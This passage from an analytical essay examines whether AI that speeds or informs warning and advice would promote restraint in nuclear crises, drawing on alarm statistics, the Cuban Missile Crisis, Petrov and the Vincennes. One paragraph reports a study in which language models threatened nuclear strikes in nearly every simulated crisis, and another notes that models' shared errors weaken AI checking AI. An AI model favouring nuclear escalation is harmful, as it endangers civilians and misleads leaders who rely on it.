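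Governments could also lose the minutes by economising. Horowitz points out that a state which fully trusted its warning software might employ fewer watch officers. In Erskine's collection of policy briefs, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen argues that decisions on the use of force need some deliberate slack. His example is the "just in time" supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because they had no spare capacity. A government that wanted AI to give its leaders time would have to protect that time, for instance by forbidding staff to press for an answer before a set time.

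### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that each time a warning system checks its data, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the checks made when there is no attack. If an alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9 per cent, though an attack may seem almost certain.

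Counting cases shows why. In 10 million such occasions there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. On the other 9,999,000 occasions it would raise 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

990 ÷ (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9 per cent.

Now add a second system, equally accurate, whose errors have nothing to do with the first system's errors. It confirms about 980 of the 990 real attacks but repeats only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. After two alarms, the chance of an attack is

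980 ÷ (980 + 10) ≈ 99 per cent.

If the second system doesn't raise an alarm, the chance drops to about 1 in 1,000. Either way, the leaders know far more than they did after one alarm. Better software in the first system can't easily match this. Even if it cut false alarms tenfold, a single alarm would still be wrong about half the time.

The second check takes time, however. Sankaran describes how the American system combines satellites, which detect a missile while its engines burn, with radars, which can track it only once it has come over the horizon. Depending on its trajectory, a missile may take between eight and 35 minutes to arrive. Suppose the radar result would reach leaders one minute after they had to decide. They would have to act on a 9 per cent chance of attack. If faster analysis saved two minutes, they would have the radar result before deciding, and it would change that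 estimate to either 99 per cent or 0.1 per cent. This is perhaps the best argument that speed can serve restraint, because a small saving of time gives leaders another source of evidence.

### When the second check repeats the first mistake

The jump from 9 to 99 per cent depends on the two systems failing independently. If whatever caused a false alarm in the first system tends to cause one in the second, a second alarm is much weaker evidence. The table varies only how often the second system repeats a false alarm.

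| Chance that the second system repeats a false alarm | Double false alarms in 10 million occasions | Chance of a real attack after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent (independent) | about 10 | 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | about 100 | 91 per cent |
| 10 per cent | about 1,000 | 50 per cent |
| 50 per cent | about 5,000 | 16 per cent |
| 100 per cent (an exact copy) | about 10,000 | 9 per cent |

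Leaders who believed that the checks were independent would be 99 per cent sure in every row.

Sensors can share a fault, as when the same burst of sunlight might confuse two satellites of the same design. A fault can also enter after the sensors, as in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and it displayed a false attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified that attack as real. A realistic training tape imitates every sensor at once, so all the readings would have agreed, and only somebody who could look beyond the data would have found the mistake.

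Two AI systems can share a fault because they learned from the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 resolved yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between the models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods as possible causes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem. Neither study looked at missile warning, and a radar and a heat-sensing satellite have less in common than two chatbots do. But a government that used a second company's model to check the first model's reading of an enemy's intentions might get little more than the same opinion again. *Monoculture Robust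 Learning* (2026) describes a civilian version of the problem, in which several banks use one model and a person it wrongly rejects gains little by applying to another bank.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 1 in 10,000. In a tense crisis, leaders might reasonably put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, and a single alarm would then raise it to 91 per cent. The system's error rate may also change in a crisis. Paul Scharre, who argued against Mineiro in the debate, said that AI adapts badly to situations unlike its training data, as any nuclear crisis would be. He thought the worst case was a system that performed well in peacetime, earned people's trust and then failed in the new conditions of a crisis. If its false-alarm rate rose unnoticed from 0.1 to 1 per cent, leaders would believe the chance of attack was 91 per cent when it was 50 per cent.

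Sankaran proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alerts and failures, that would look for evidence that an alert is false and present it to frightened decision-makers. A precedent is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a warning in 1983, though he relied on instinct. An algorithm that called every alert false would nearly always be right, but it would give leaders no information. The evidence from Sankaran's algorithm would be useful only if it were clearly weaker during a real attack, and there have been no real attacks on which to test that.

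People must also be willing to trust a good check. Horowitz expects users to trust new software too much at first and then, after some disappointments, too little. Officers might then ignore a system that could have exposed a false warning. He compares such officers to the Union generals in the American Civil War who kept their soldiers on muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. He concedes that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning because it would guard against automation bias.

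Lin lists conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky, including low stakes, enough time for people to review the output, and a clear correct answer to test it against. There is time to review targets chosen long before a war, but not those chosen during one. Early warning meets these conditions poorly, although it is the use in which saving minutes would help most. Lin also points to a remedy that needs no software. A state that gave up its missiles in fixed silos would no longer need to launch them before an attack destroyed them. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, would restrict the uses of AI-assisted warnings and give priority to tasks such as working out evasive manoeuvres, which do a submarine little harm if the warning is false.

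### An adviser at the table

Missile warning is a narrow problem, because most leaders in a crisis have hours or days to decide. Their difficulty is judging what the other side wants and what they could do about it. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in the same collection that people overlook software built to support human thinking, such as memory, attention, planning and self-control. Her argument matters for decisions about war because cabinets rely on senior commanders to tell them what is possible and what might follow.

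Commanders rely heavily on intuition, the trained ability to see at once what matters. This makes them fast but limits what they consider. American army guidance allows a commander who is severely short of time to have the staff develop only one course of action, which is often chosen by intuition. Software might compare many courses of action against the terrain, the weather, the available forces and the danger to civilians, and leave the commander to judge among the best few. Leaders in a crisis may also have slept very little, as had the advisers who met in the White House the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Software might track sleep and reaction times and warn commanders when they are too tired to think clearly.

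Vold warns that such tools can weaken the skills they support, and that monitoring people to improve their performance can turn into surveillance and manipulation. Tools that improve judgement about how to fight may also not improve judgement about whether to fight. A commander with a well-prepared plan may instead make a more persuasive case for using it.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of international relations, make a more direct case for restraint. Their brief in Erskine's collection centres on "security dilemma sensibility". A leader with this sensibility is open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and that the leader's own actions helped cause that fear. Suppose Belan moves missile batteries to its coast, and Arvia's officers take the moves as preparations for an attack. Software that had tracked both sides' movements might show that each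 Belanese step came two days after an Arvian exercise. Arvia's president could then try cancelling the next exercise before doing anything more dangerous.

Wheeler and Holmes apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed Soviet leaders. These thought experiments show how AI could have helped, not that it would have. They also caution that data can crowd out the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their view that software cannot feel fear or trust. That detachment may be an advantage in reading an angry opponent, but fear of nuclear war has also made people careful. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* examines three close calls in which somebody's judgement was more sensible than the doctrine of the day, and expresses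 doubt that a machine trained in that doctrine would have acted as sensibly. It adds that nobody should count on people to show such restraint every time.

Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, proposes using AI to estimate an enemy's reactions. In his example, American planners ask what China would do if they destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. A president who saw a 12 per cent chance of nuclear attack might well call off the strike. But nobody could check the figures, because no comparable case exists, and Lin considers judging intent one of the tasks least suited to AI. If the model wrongly put the nuclear risk at 1 per cent, the strike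 would look safe. Erskine uses the term "predicted permissibility" for the danger that software makes complicated judgements about war seem more certain than they are, and so makes starting a war seem more acceptable.

Leo Keay avoids part of this problem by not trying to predict what will happen. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he describes running language models through hundreds of simulated crises to map the ways a conflict could escalate. In his simulations, nuclear use usually began when one side was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival as a state was in doubt. Leaders could use this result to question a plan that assumes the enemy will hold back until its survival is at stake. But because the simulated nuclear wars often stayed limited, leaders could also draw the more dangerous lesson that a nuclear war can be contained. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight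 at the Brink* warns that vivid machine-written scenarios could make unlikely paths to nuclear war seem normal.

The strongest doubt about any AI adviser is that its advice may favour force. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that leading language models threatened nuclear strikes in nearly every crisis they played. Software that gives leaders more options does little for peace if it ranks the violent ones first. Even neutral software could make force easier to choose, because a person who has a machine's backing will probably feel less pressure over launching a nuclear weapon, as RSIS (2025) argues.

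### The Taiwan workshop

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) is the best-known attempt to think through such an adviser in a specific crisis. Chivvis and Kavanagh, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published it in June 2024. They imagined a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and asked a group of technology and regional experts what AI would change. They asked the group to consider a hypothetical assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences.

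The experts immediately wanted to know more about the AI assistant, and why it recommended what it did, before they would trust it. They also wanted to compare its recommendations with the views of the human specialists in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions, even though it sorts information quickly, because it also produces more material for people to weigh and authenticate.

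An opponent's AI could also slow leaders down. The experts considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish whether it was real, but an angry public might already be demanding action, and proof that it was fake might come too late to calm anyone. The experts also found Chinese moves harder to interpret when they were told that China had removed humans from part of its decision-making. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. This is evidence against the hope that states could excuse an accident by blaming a machine.

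Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI assistant could either reduce or worsen groupthink, the tendency of a close group to settle on one view without testing it. The assistant could present arguments against the favoured plan or suggest options that nobody had raised, which might stop the group from fixing on the first proposal it heard or the latest report it received. But if the members trust the machine's judgment over their own, they may all adopt its view. One expert compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst would hesitate to contradict either. The outcome may depend on whether the assistant is told to give a single recommendation, which everyone can simply agree with, or to produce the best case against the president's preferred option, which would at least give doubters an argument to quote.

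Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the richest departments to build the best AI systems, which in Washington would probably mean the defence department. Its system might propose different actions from one built by diplomats, and could increase the military's influence over leaders' decisions.

The workshop was a discussion exercise with an imaginary assistant, and Chivvis and Kavanagh report no comparison group that faced the same blockade without the assistant. The experts' questions show what careful people want to know when they first hear about such a tool, but not how many minutes a real cabinet would lose or whether it would choose force less often.

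### What slowness costs

Even if AI slows decisions, the delay may not produce restraint. Ministers who spend an hour asking how a model works have an hour less to discuss what China wants. Chivvis and Kavanagh themselves warn that a slower United States could lose the initiative and find itself always reacting to its adversary. Schelling's model suggests a worse danger. If Arvia knows that Belan's leaders will spend the first hours of any crisis questioning their software, a surprise attack on Belan becomes more likely to succeed, and so more tempting. Belan can safely be slow only if its forces can survive a first strike. Zala notes that AI might help here too, since software that spots anomalies could make a state more confident that its retaliatory forces would survive.

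Governments could avoid much of the delay by asking their questions in advance. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend that officials train with these systems before a crisis, so that they know where the advice is reliable. This training would improve their questions, but it would also remove some of the delay seen in the workshop, where the experts hesitated partly because the assistant was new to them. Ministers who had used one every day for five years might ask far fewer questions, whether or not its advice deserved their trust.

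## What past crises show about time to decide

Nobody yet knows what a cabinet would do with the hours an AI system saved it, but for a few past crises, historians know roughly how much time leaders had and how they used it. They know most about the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, partly because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings.

### Thirteen days in October

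On Sunday 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. The next day analysts studying the pictures found Soviet missiles that could carry nuclear warheads as far as Washington. Kennedy said in his *Address to the nation about the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) that he received the first hard information at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 16 October. When his advisers met that day, they talked mostly about bombing. Kennedy told them that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, but left open whether it would also attack airfields or invade.

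He then waited, ordering more reconnaissance flights, keeping the discovery secret and letting the advisers argue. On 18 October he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but did not reveal what he knew, according to a caption in Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969). By 20 October he had chosen a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. He announced it on television on 22 October. The same day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, he raised the alert level of most American commands, and the air force sent bombers to thirty civilian airfields.

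In a *Television and Radio Interview* (1962) with three journalists on 17 December, President Kennedy said about 15 people had debated how to respond to the Cuban missile crisis for five or six days and had often changed their minds. If they had had to act in the first 24 hours, he said, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did". He thought the quarantine had the advantage of being a minimum first step that left room for stronger ones if it failed.

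The recordings support the president's main point, since they show that he began the week leaning towards an air strike, though he had reason to make his own success sound deliberate. When he showed the evidence to members of Congress on the Monday, several proposed a different course, and he believed they would have changed their minds if they had spent five days on it, as his advisers had. This rough comparison is suggestive, but the members of Congress differed from the advisers in more than the time they had.

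In the same interview, Kennedy recalled that his advisers had been unanimous about the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by exiles, and had been wrong. Officials had worked on that plan for about a year, so time alone does not ensure a good decision. Kennedy also complained that his government had taken many weeks to agree on a reply to a Soviet note. He saw it as part of his job to hurry the departments along: "Otherwise you can wait while the world collapses." He evidently wanted fast staff work and slow deliberation, and saw no conflict between them.

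Some decisions in the Cuban missile crisis were made much faster than the famous one. On Saturday 27 October a Soviet air-defence missile in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had fired without permission from Moscow, so the escalation was accidental. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States would answer such a loss by attacking the missile site responsible. Kennedy had to overrule that plan to gain time, and he put off the attack that afternoon.

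On the same day, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew, hot and breathing bad air, had lost contact with Moscow and apparently did not know what the signal meant. By one officer's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, until Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped to calm him. Other survivors remembered it differently, and some doubt that the captain came close to firing, but in every version the people involved had only minutes to decide and almost no information.

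That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, offered the Soviet ambassador a settlement and asked for an answer by the next day. The Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would quietly remove its own missiles from Turkey. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted on 28 October. He had the main part of his answer broadcast on Moscow radio because diplomatic messages were taking hours to arrive.

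| Decision | Who had to make it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| How to respond to the missiles | Kennedy | Six days |
| Whether to send ships across the quarantine line | Khrushchev | About a day and a half |
| Whether to retaliate for the U-2 | Kennedy | Hours, which he extended |
| Whether B-59 was under attack | Savitsky | Minutes |
| Whether to accept the settlement | Khrushchev | Overnight |

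Kennedy had six days to decide largely because the discovery of the Soviet missiles in Cuba stayed secret. Khrushchev had no such time, because he learned of the discovery just before the world did. In the JFK Library's *Duck and Cover*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says Khrushchev panicked because his missiles were not yet ready to fire. A president today might not get six private days either, because commercial satellites photograph most of the world and anybody with image-recognition software could find missile sites and publish their locations.

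### What Washington did not know

The Americans knew there were missiles in Cuba, but they never established during the crisis that the nuclear warheads had arrived. They also did not know that the Soviet force had close to a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for use against an invading army or fleet. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned this only at a conference in Havana in 1992. Historians still argue over whether the Soviet commander in Cuba could have used them without Moscow's permission. American intelligence also greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island, which was around 40,000.

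An air strike was therefore much more dangerous than its advocates believed. Brookings suggests it could have led to nuclear use through submarine commanders attacking American warships or Soviet troops attacking the American base at Guantánamo Bay, either of which would have been inadvertent escalation.

Six days of deliberation did not correct the mistake Kennedy's advisers had made about which weapons were in Cuba. They discussed many risks, but could not consider weapons they didn't know existed. They avoided the danger because they chose a cautious first step for other reasons. The extra time helped Kennedy compare his options much more than it helped him learn what was in Cuba.

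### If the analysis had been faster

In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (1997), Berkoff, an American army major, considered how software that could learn and reason would have affected decisions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and concluded that it would have helped. He expected such software to make decisions both faster and better, and he wanted the United States to decide and act faster than its rivals. Kennedy's account of the crisis suggests that faster decisions might have been worse. Counterfactuals about imaginary software depend heavily on what their authors assume it can do, so it is more useful to ask which facts would have had to be different.

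On the face of it, faster analysis would have given Kennedy eight days to decide instead of six. The film took about two days to get from the aircraft to the president. If software had cut that to an hour, he would have seen the pictures on Sunday, two days further from his main deadline, the day when the missiles could fire. On the pessimistic view, faster analysis would have brought an air strike before anyone had worked out the quarantine. But that would have required Kennedy to act on his first inclination, which was to strike, and nothing obliged him to do so at once.

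The pessimistic version becomes stronger if the software also changes what a strike seems likely to achieve. Later flights that week found more missile sites, so an attack on the first day would have missed some. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the strike told Kennedy that he could not promise to destroy every missile. That doubt was one of the best arguments for the quarantine. A system that combined all the photographs into a complete-looking list of targets, each with a high confidence level, might have removed that doubt. Kennedy could then have deliberated for the full six days and still chosen to bomb, without knowing about the tactical weapons.

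Better image analysis would not have found the missiles in Cuba earlier, because there were no images of the sites to analyse. The missiles had begun to arrive in September, but for about five weeks before 14 October no U-2 flew over the part of the island where crews were building the first sites, because officials feared losing an aircraft to the new air defences. AI software would have had to work from other material, mainly reports by agents and refugees, some of whom had seen very long trailers on the roads at night. Analysts had received a great many such reports, and most had been wrong. The software would have had to pick out the few good ones, and officials would have had to find its results convincing enough to risk a flight.

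To predict the Soviet missiles in Cuba, an AI system would also have had to disagree with the experts. In September 1962 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles there, partly because it was not known to have done anything similar before. A system trained on past Soviet behaviour could easily have reached the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, argues that a model trained on past data will tend to treat the outbreak of war as improbable because wars are rare. CSIS finds this reassuring because it makes a false prediction of war less likely, but in September 1962 the same tendency would have caused a system to miss the missiles.

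If the software had succeeded and Kennedy had known about the missiles by the end of September, he would have had more than two extra weeks to decide. The first nuclear warheads did not reach Cuba until 4 October, so a quarantine might have kept them out. A quick air strike would also have been far less dangerous than in late October, and perhaps more tempting for that reason. Earlier warning would have made both restraint and force safer, and it isn't obvious which Kennedy would have preferred.

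A third possibility is that AI corrects the most serious American mistake. The journalist Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), reports that American aircraft photographed a bunker at Bejucal that held warheads for the medium-range missiles. Analysts considered whether it was a nuclear store but ruled it out because it had too little fencing. Software trained to recognize American nuclear stores might have missed it for the same reason, though software that tracked the unusual vans parked there and at the missile sites might have done better. But Brookings points out that no sensor could prove warheads were absent, and that the doctrine of the day could have made destroying the missiles look like the cautious choice.

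CSIS also asked what the crisis would look like "at machine speed", and ran two exercises with 29 people who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players faced a fictional nuclear rival and chose from diplomatic, economic, informational and military responses. One group knew how far the rival had adopted AI and the other did not. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. With only 29 players, the study could have missed any effect that was not large. The exercises also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI and did not change the speed of the players' own analysis, so they are a better test of suspicion about a rival's AI than of machine speed.

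### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when a satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. According to Brookings, real warheads would have landed within perhaps 20 minutes. The alarms were false, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He could not launch anything himself, but if he had reported an attack, the report would have gone up to people who could. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, since so few would do little damage and would certainly bring retaliation. This is informal reasoning from base rates, like the calculation showing that a single alarm from a good system is still probably wrong. Petrov reached his answer by considering what an enemy would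 want, which he could not have learned from the satellite data.

Petrov decided quickly, though people often cite him as a reason to give humans more time. He called the alarm false before ground radars could have confirmed or refuted it, and he later said he had been far from certain. So a fast decision can be the restrained one. Speed seems to have mattered less than what Petrov believed when the alarm sounded. Many Soviet officials expected an attack that year, and an officer who shared that expectation could have used the same few minutes to report one. Brookings suggests that such an officer might have read five missiles as an attempt to kill the leadership.

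Better software could have recognised the glare and not raised the alarm. Processing the same false signal faster would have helped only if Petrov's superiors had used the minutes saved to wait for radar data.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles at them. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack, when it was climbing on a scheduled route to Dubai.

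Accounts of the disaster differ over what Aegis indicated. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry and had the ship's data tapes, concluded in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that Aegis had worked as designed. It had shown the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit. It had also recorded only a Mode III identification signal, which civilian aircraft send, though military aircraft can too. The crew's recollections differ from the tapes.

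| Distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | about 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The altitudes that several people recalled are too high at first and too low later, so together they describe a dive that never happened. Events after the missile launch probably distorted some of these memories. Fogarty traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck it, when it was falling into the sea.

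The identification as an F-14 began early in the flight, when an operator saw a Mode II signal, which only military aircraft send, and matched it to the airliner. The signal appeared on a separate device that did not follow the target automatically. The operator had left the device pointing at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, and it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The signal never entered the main Aegis record of the flight. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but the ship's equipment played a part in the mistake.

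*The Fog of War* (2018), a later navy history by Samuel Cox, adds another explanation. Cox writes that the captain, Will Rogers, asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474. By then the computers had given the airliner a new number and assigned 4474 to a distant American jet, which was descending at 450 knots, so the crew's answer was accurate but described the wrong aircraft. Fogarty had ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft carried the same track number at once during the critical minutes. But his timeline records that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch, and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been flying at about 380. This evidence fits Cox's account well but does not prove it.

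Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship had just turned so hard at 30 knots that loose equipment flew around the control room. He also knew that waiting could be fatal. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, whose crew had not fired in time, and 37 sailors had died.

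Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but when it did, he held off because it was giving off no fighter radar signals. His information got worse during the extra minute. A petty officer began calling out, louder each time, that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. The adviser later explained that he had trusted people he had worked with before. Navy doctors who studied the crew called the petty officer's mistake "scenario fulfillment", meaning that someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit that expectation.

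The officers listened to each other and did not look at what the machine showed, so this is neither automation bias nor quite algorithm aversion. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system. When senior officers reviewed the inquiry, General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one item would have changed the outcome with so little time left.

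Crowe also noticed a design fault in the displays. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude, and the smaller consoles gave it only as a number, so an operator had to compare readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe wanted the display to show "ascending" or "descending", which modern software could do. Such software could also have matched the aircraft to the airline timetable. A sailor had searched the timetable in poor light and misread it, partly because the flight was late and Iran and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew already had enough data, so collecting it faster would have helped little. They needed a person or a program to put the two or three important facts in front of Rogers.

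The best comparison is with the frigate *Sides*, which was about 18 miles away and whose crew watched the same aircraft during the same minutes with less advanced equipment. According to Cox, its captain, David Carlson, judged the contact to be an airliner, partly because it was climbing. He did not tell Rogers, because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced equipment, had better information. Carlson had the easier problem, since the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it, but he still identified the aircraft correctly in the time available.

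Some of the time pressure was avoidable. Cox writes that Rogers had violated standing orders by taking his ship into Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats, and that captains of other ships thought he had got himself into the trouble. A commander who sails close to an enemy airfield will have only minutes to judge any aircraft that takes off from it, even with good software.

### Comparing many crises

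Single cases can support almost any lesson, so political scientists have tried to compare crises systematically. Ole Holsti, in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), compared the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with the summer of 1914. He and his colleagues coded what European leaders wrote about threats, time and options in the weeks before the First World War. As the crisis worsened, the leaders wrote more about the shortage of time and came to believe that their own side had few choices left while their opponents still had many. Each government therefore thought it was up to the others to stop. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried to slow events down and leave the other a way out.

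Holsti's comparison partly supports the fear that time pressure narrows the options people see. But the leaders of 1914 had more time in total than Kennedy did. Over five weeks passed between the assassination of the Austrian archduke and Britain's entry into the war. The pressure came at the end, and governments created much of it themselves. Austria-Hungary spent almost four weeks preparing an ultimatum and then gave Serbia 48 hours to answer it. Germany later gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising. Faster analysis would have helped Serbia somewhat, but the Austrians had written the ultimatum expecting a refusal.

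In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) studied how American presidents made decisions in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975, counting how many of seven symptoms of poor decision-making each case showed. The symptoms, taken from an earlier book by Irving Janis and Leon Mann, were failing to survey the alternatives, failing to survey the objectives, ignoring the risks of the preferred choice, searching poorly for information, interpreting it with bias, never reconsidering rejected options, and neglecting to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated each crisis's outcome for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

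This is some of the best evidence that careful deliberation goes with less conflict, but none of the seven symptoms is a shortage of time. A president could take a month and still search badly for information, or consider several alternatives in an afternoon. The study therefore supports the view that thoroughness helps, but it tells us about speed only if haste makes people less thorough, which laboratory experiments can test more directly.

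Another problem with the coding is that scholars who know a policy ended in disaster are likely to look harder for mistakes in how leaders chose it, and anyone who codes decisions from their books will inherit that bias. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) argued that for the Cuban case, the best documented of the 19, Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete, which put both their conclusions and their criteria in doubt. The objection is serious because Janis had long treated Kennedy's handling of the crisis as a model of good group decision-making. If the recordings show a more muddled process, one of the best outcomes in the sample came from a worse procedure than the coders thought. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied with a defense of their assessment, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The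 worry about sources is reasonable, though, because *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how the early books portrayed a heroic president and how former officials then wrote memoirs that still claimed victory.

Two later studies looked for the causes of poor procedure. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) returned to the 19 crises and identified five conditions that came before the errors, including closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership. Shortage of time was not one of the five. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 cases from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 experts rate the outcomes. How the group was organised and how it handled information were both related to the level of conflict that followed, while the situation the group faced made very little difference. Studies of this kind usually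 count stress and short deadlines as part of the situation, so the result fits poorly with the view that speed is the main danger.

It does not refute them, however, because most of these decisions took days or weeks, and we cannot learn from such a sample what happens when leaders have ten minutes. Similarly, a study of people who sleep between six and nine hours might find that sleep hardly affects their work, but we could conclude little from it about people who have not slept at all.

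### Few cases, and some luck

The definition of a crisis creates a further difficulty. Hermann (1969), in *Crisis as situational variable*, complained that studies of crises rarely added up to general knowledge, and proposed defining a crisis by three features: a serious threat, surprise and a short time to respond. Many scholars adopted some version of this definition. But if every case in a sample has a short response time by definition, the sample cannot show what more time would have changed.

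The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. Suppose there have been ten close calls. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 90 per cent. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, it would still be about 35 per cent. A clean record therefore favours the lower figure by less than three to one, and someone who strongly suspected that the risk was high should not change their mind much. If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, historians might now blame Kennedy's six days of delay for the disaster that followed.

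Luck makes it hard to judge procedures by their results. Kennedy could not have known that the quarantine would avoid a danger he had never heard of, and Rogers would have looked prudent if the aircraft had been an F-14. The famous cases are also unusual because people tend to study disasters and near-disasters, such as the *Vincennes* shootdown, which killed 290 people, and the Petrov incident, which could have killed millions. On 2 July 1988, the day before Rogers fired, another American cruiser, the *Halsey*, warned off an approaching Iranian F-14 near the same strait. Almost nobody has written about how long the *Halsey*'s crew took to decide.

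## Experiments on more information: speed, accuracy and confidence

Psychologists can study the effect of extra information by giving two groups of people the same decision with different amounts of information, which is impossible with a real event like the Cuban missile crisis. Surprisingly few of these experiments have timed the decisions. Most have measured accuracy, confidence or the willingness to choose at all, so some of what they imply about speed has to be inferred. A simple mathematical model makes the inferences easier to check.

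### Evidence, caution and decision time

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, describes a quick choice between two options as a running score of the evidence. Suppose a radar operator must decide whether an aircraft is hostile or harmless. His score starts at zero, and each piece of evidence moves it up towards "hostile" or down towards "harmless". He decides when it reaches an upper bound, *a*, or a lower bound, −*a*. On average the score moves towards the correct answer at a rate *v*, but random noise also moves it, so it sometimes reaches the wrong bound first.

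The rate v measures how clear the evidence is. The bound a measures the operator's caution, since a higher bound means that he wants more evidence before he commits himself. With the noise set to 1,

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2av)).

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and time is in arbitrary units.

| Case | v | a | Mean decision time | Errors |
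|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 12 per cent |
| Clearer evidence | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 2 per cent |
| Clearer evidence, more caution | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.03 per cent |
| Conflicting evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 27 per cent |

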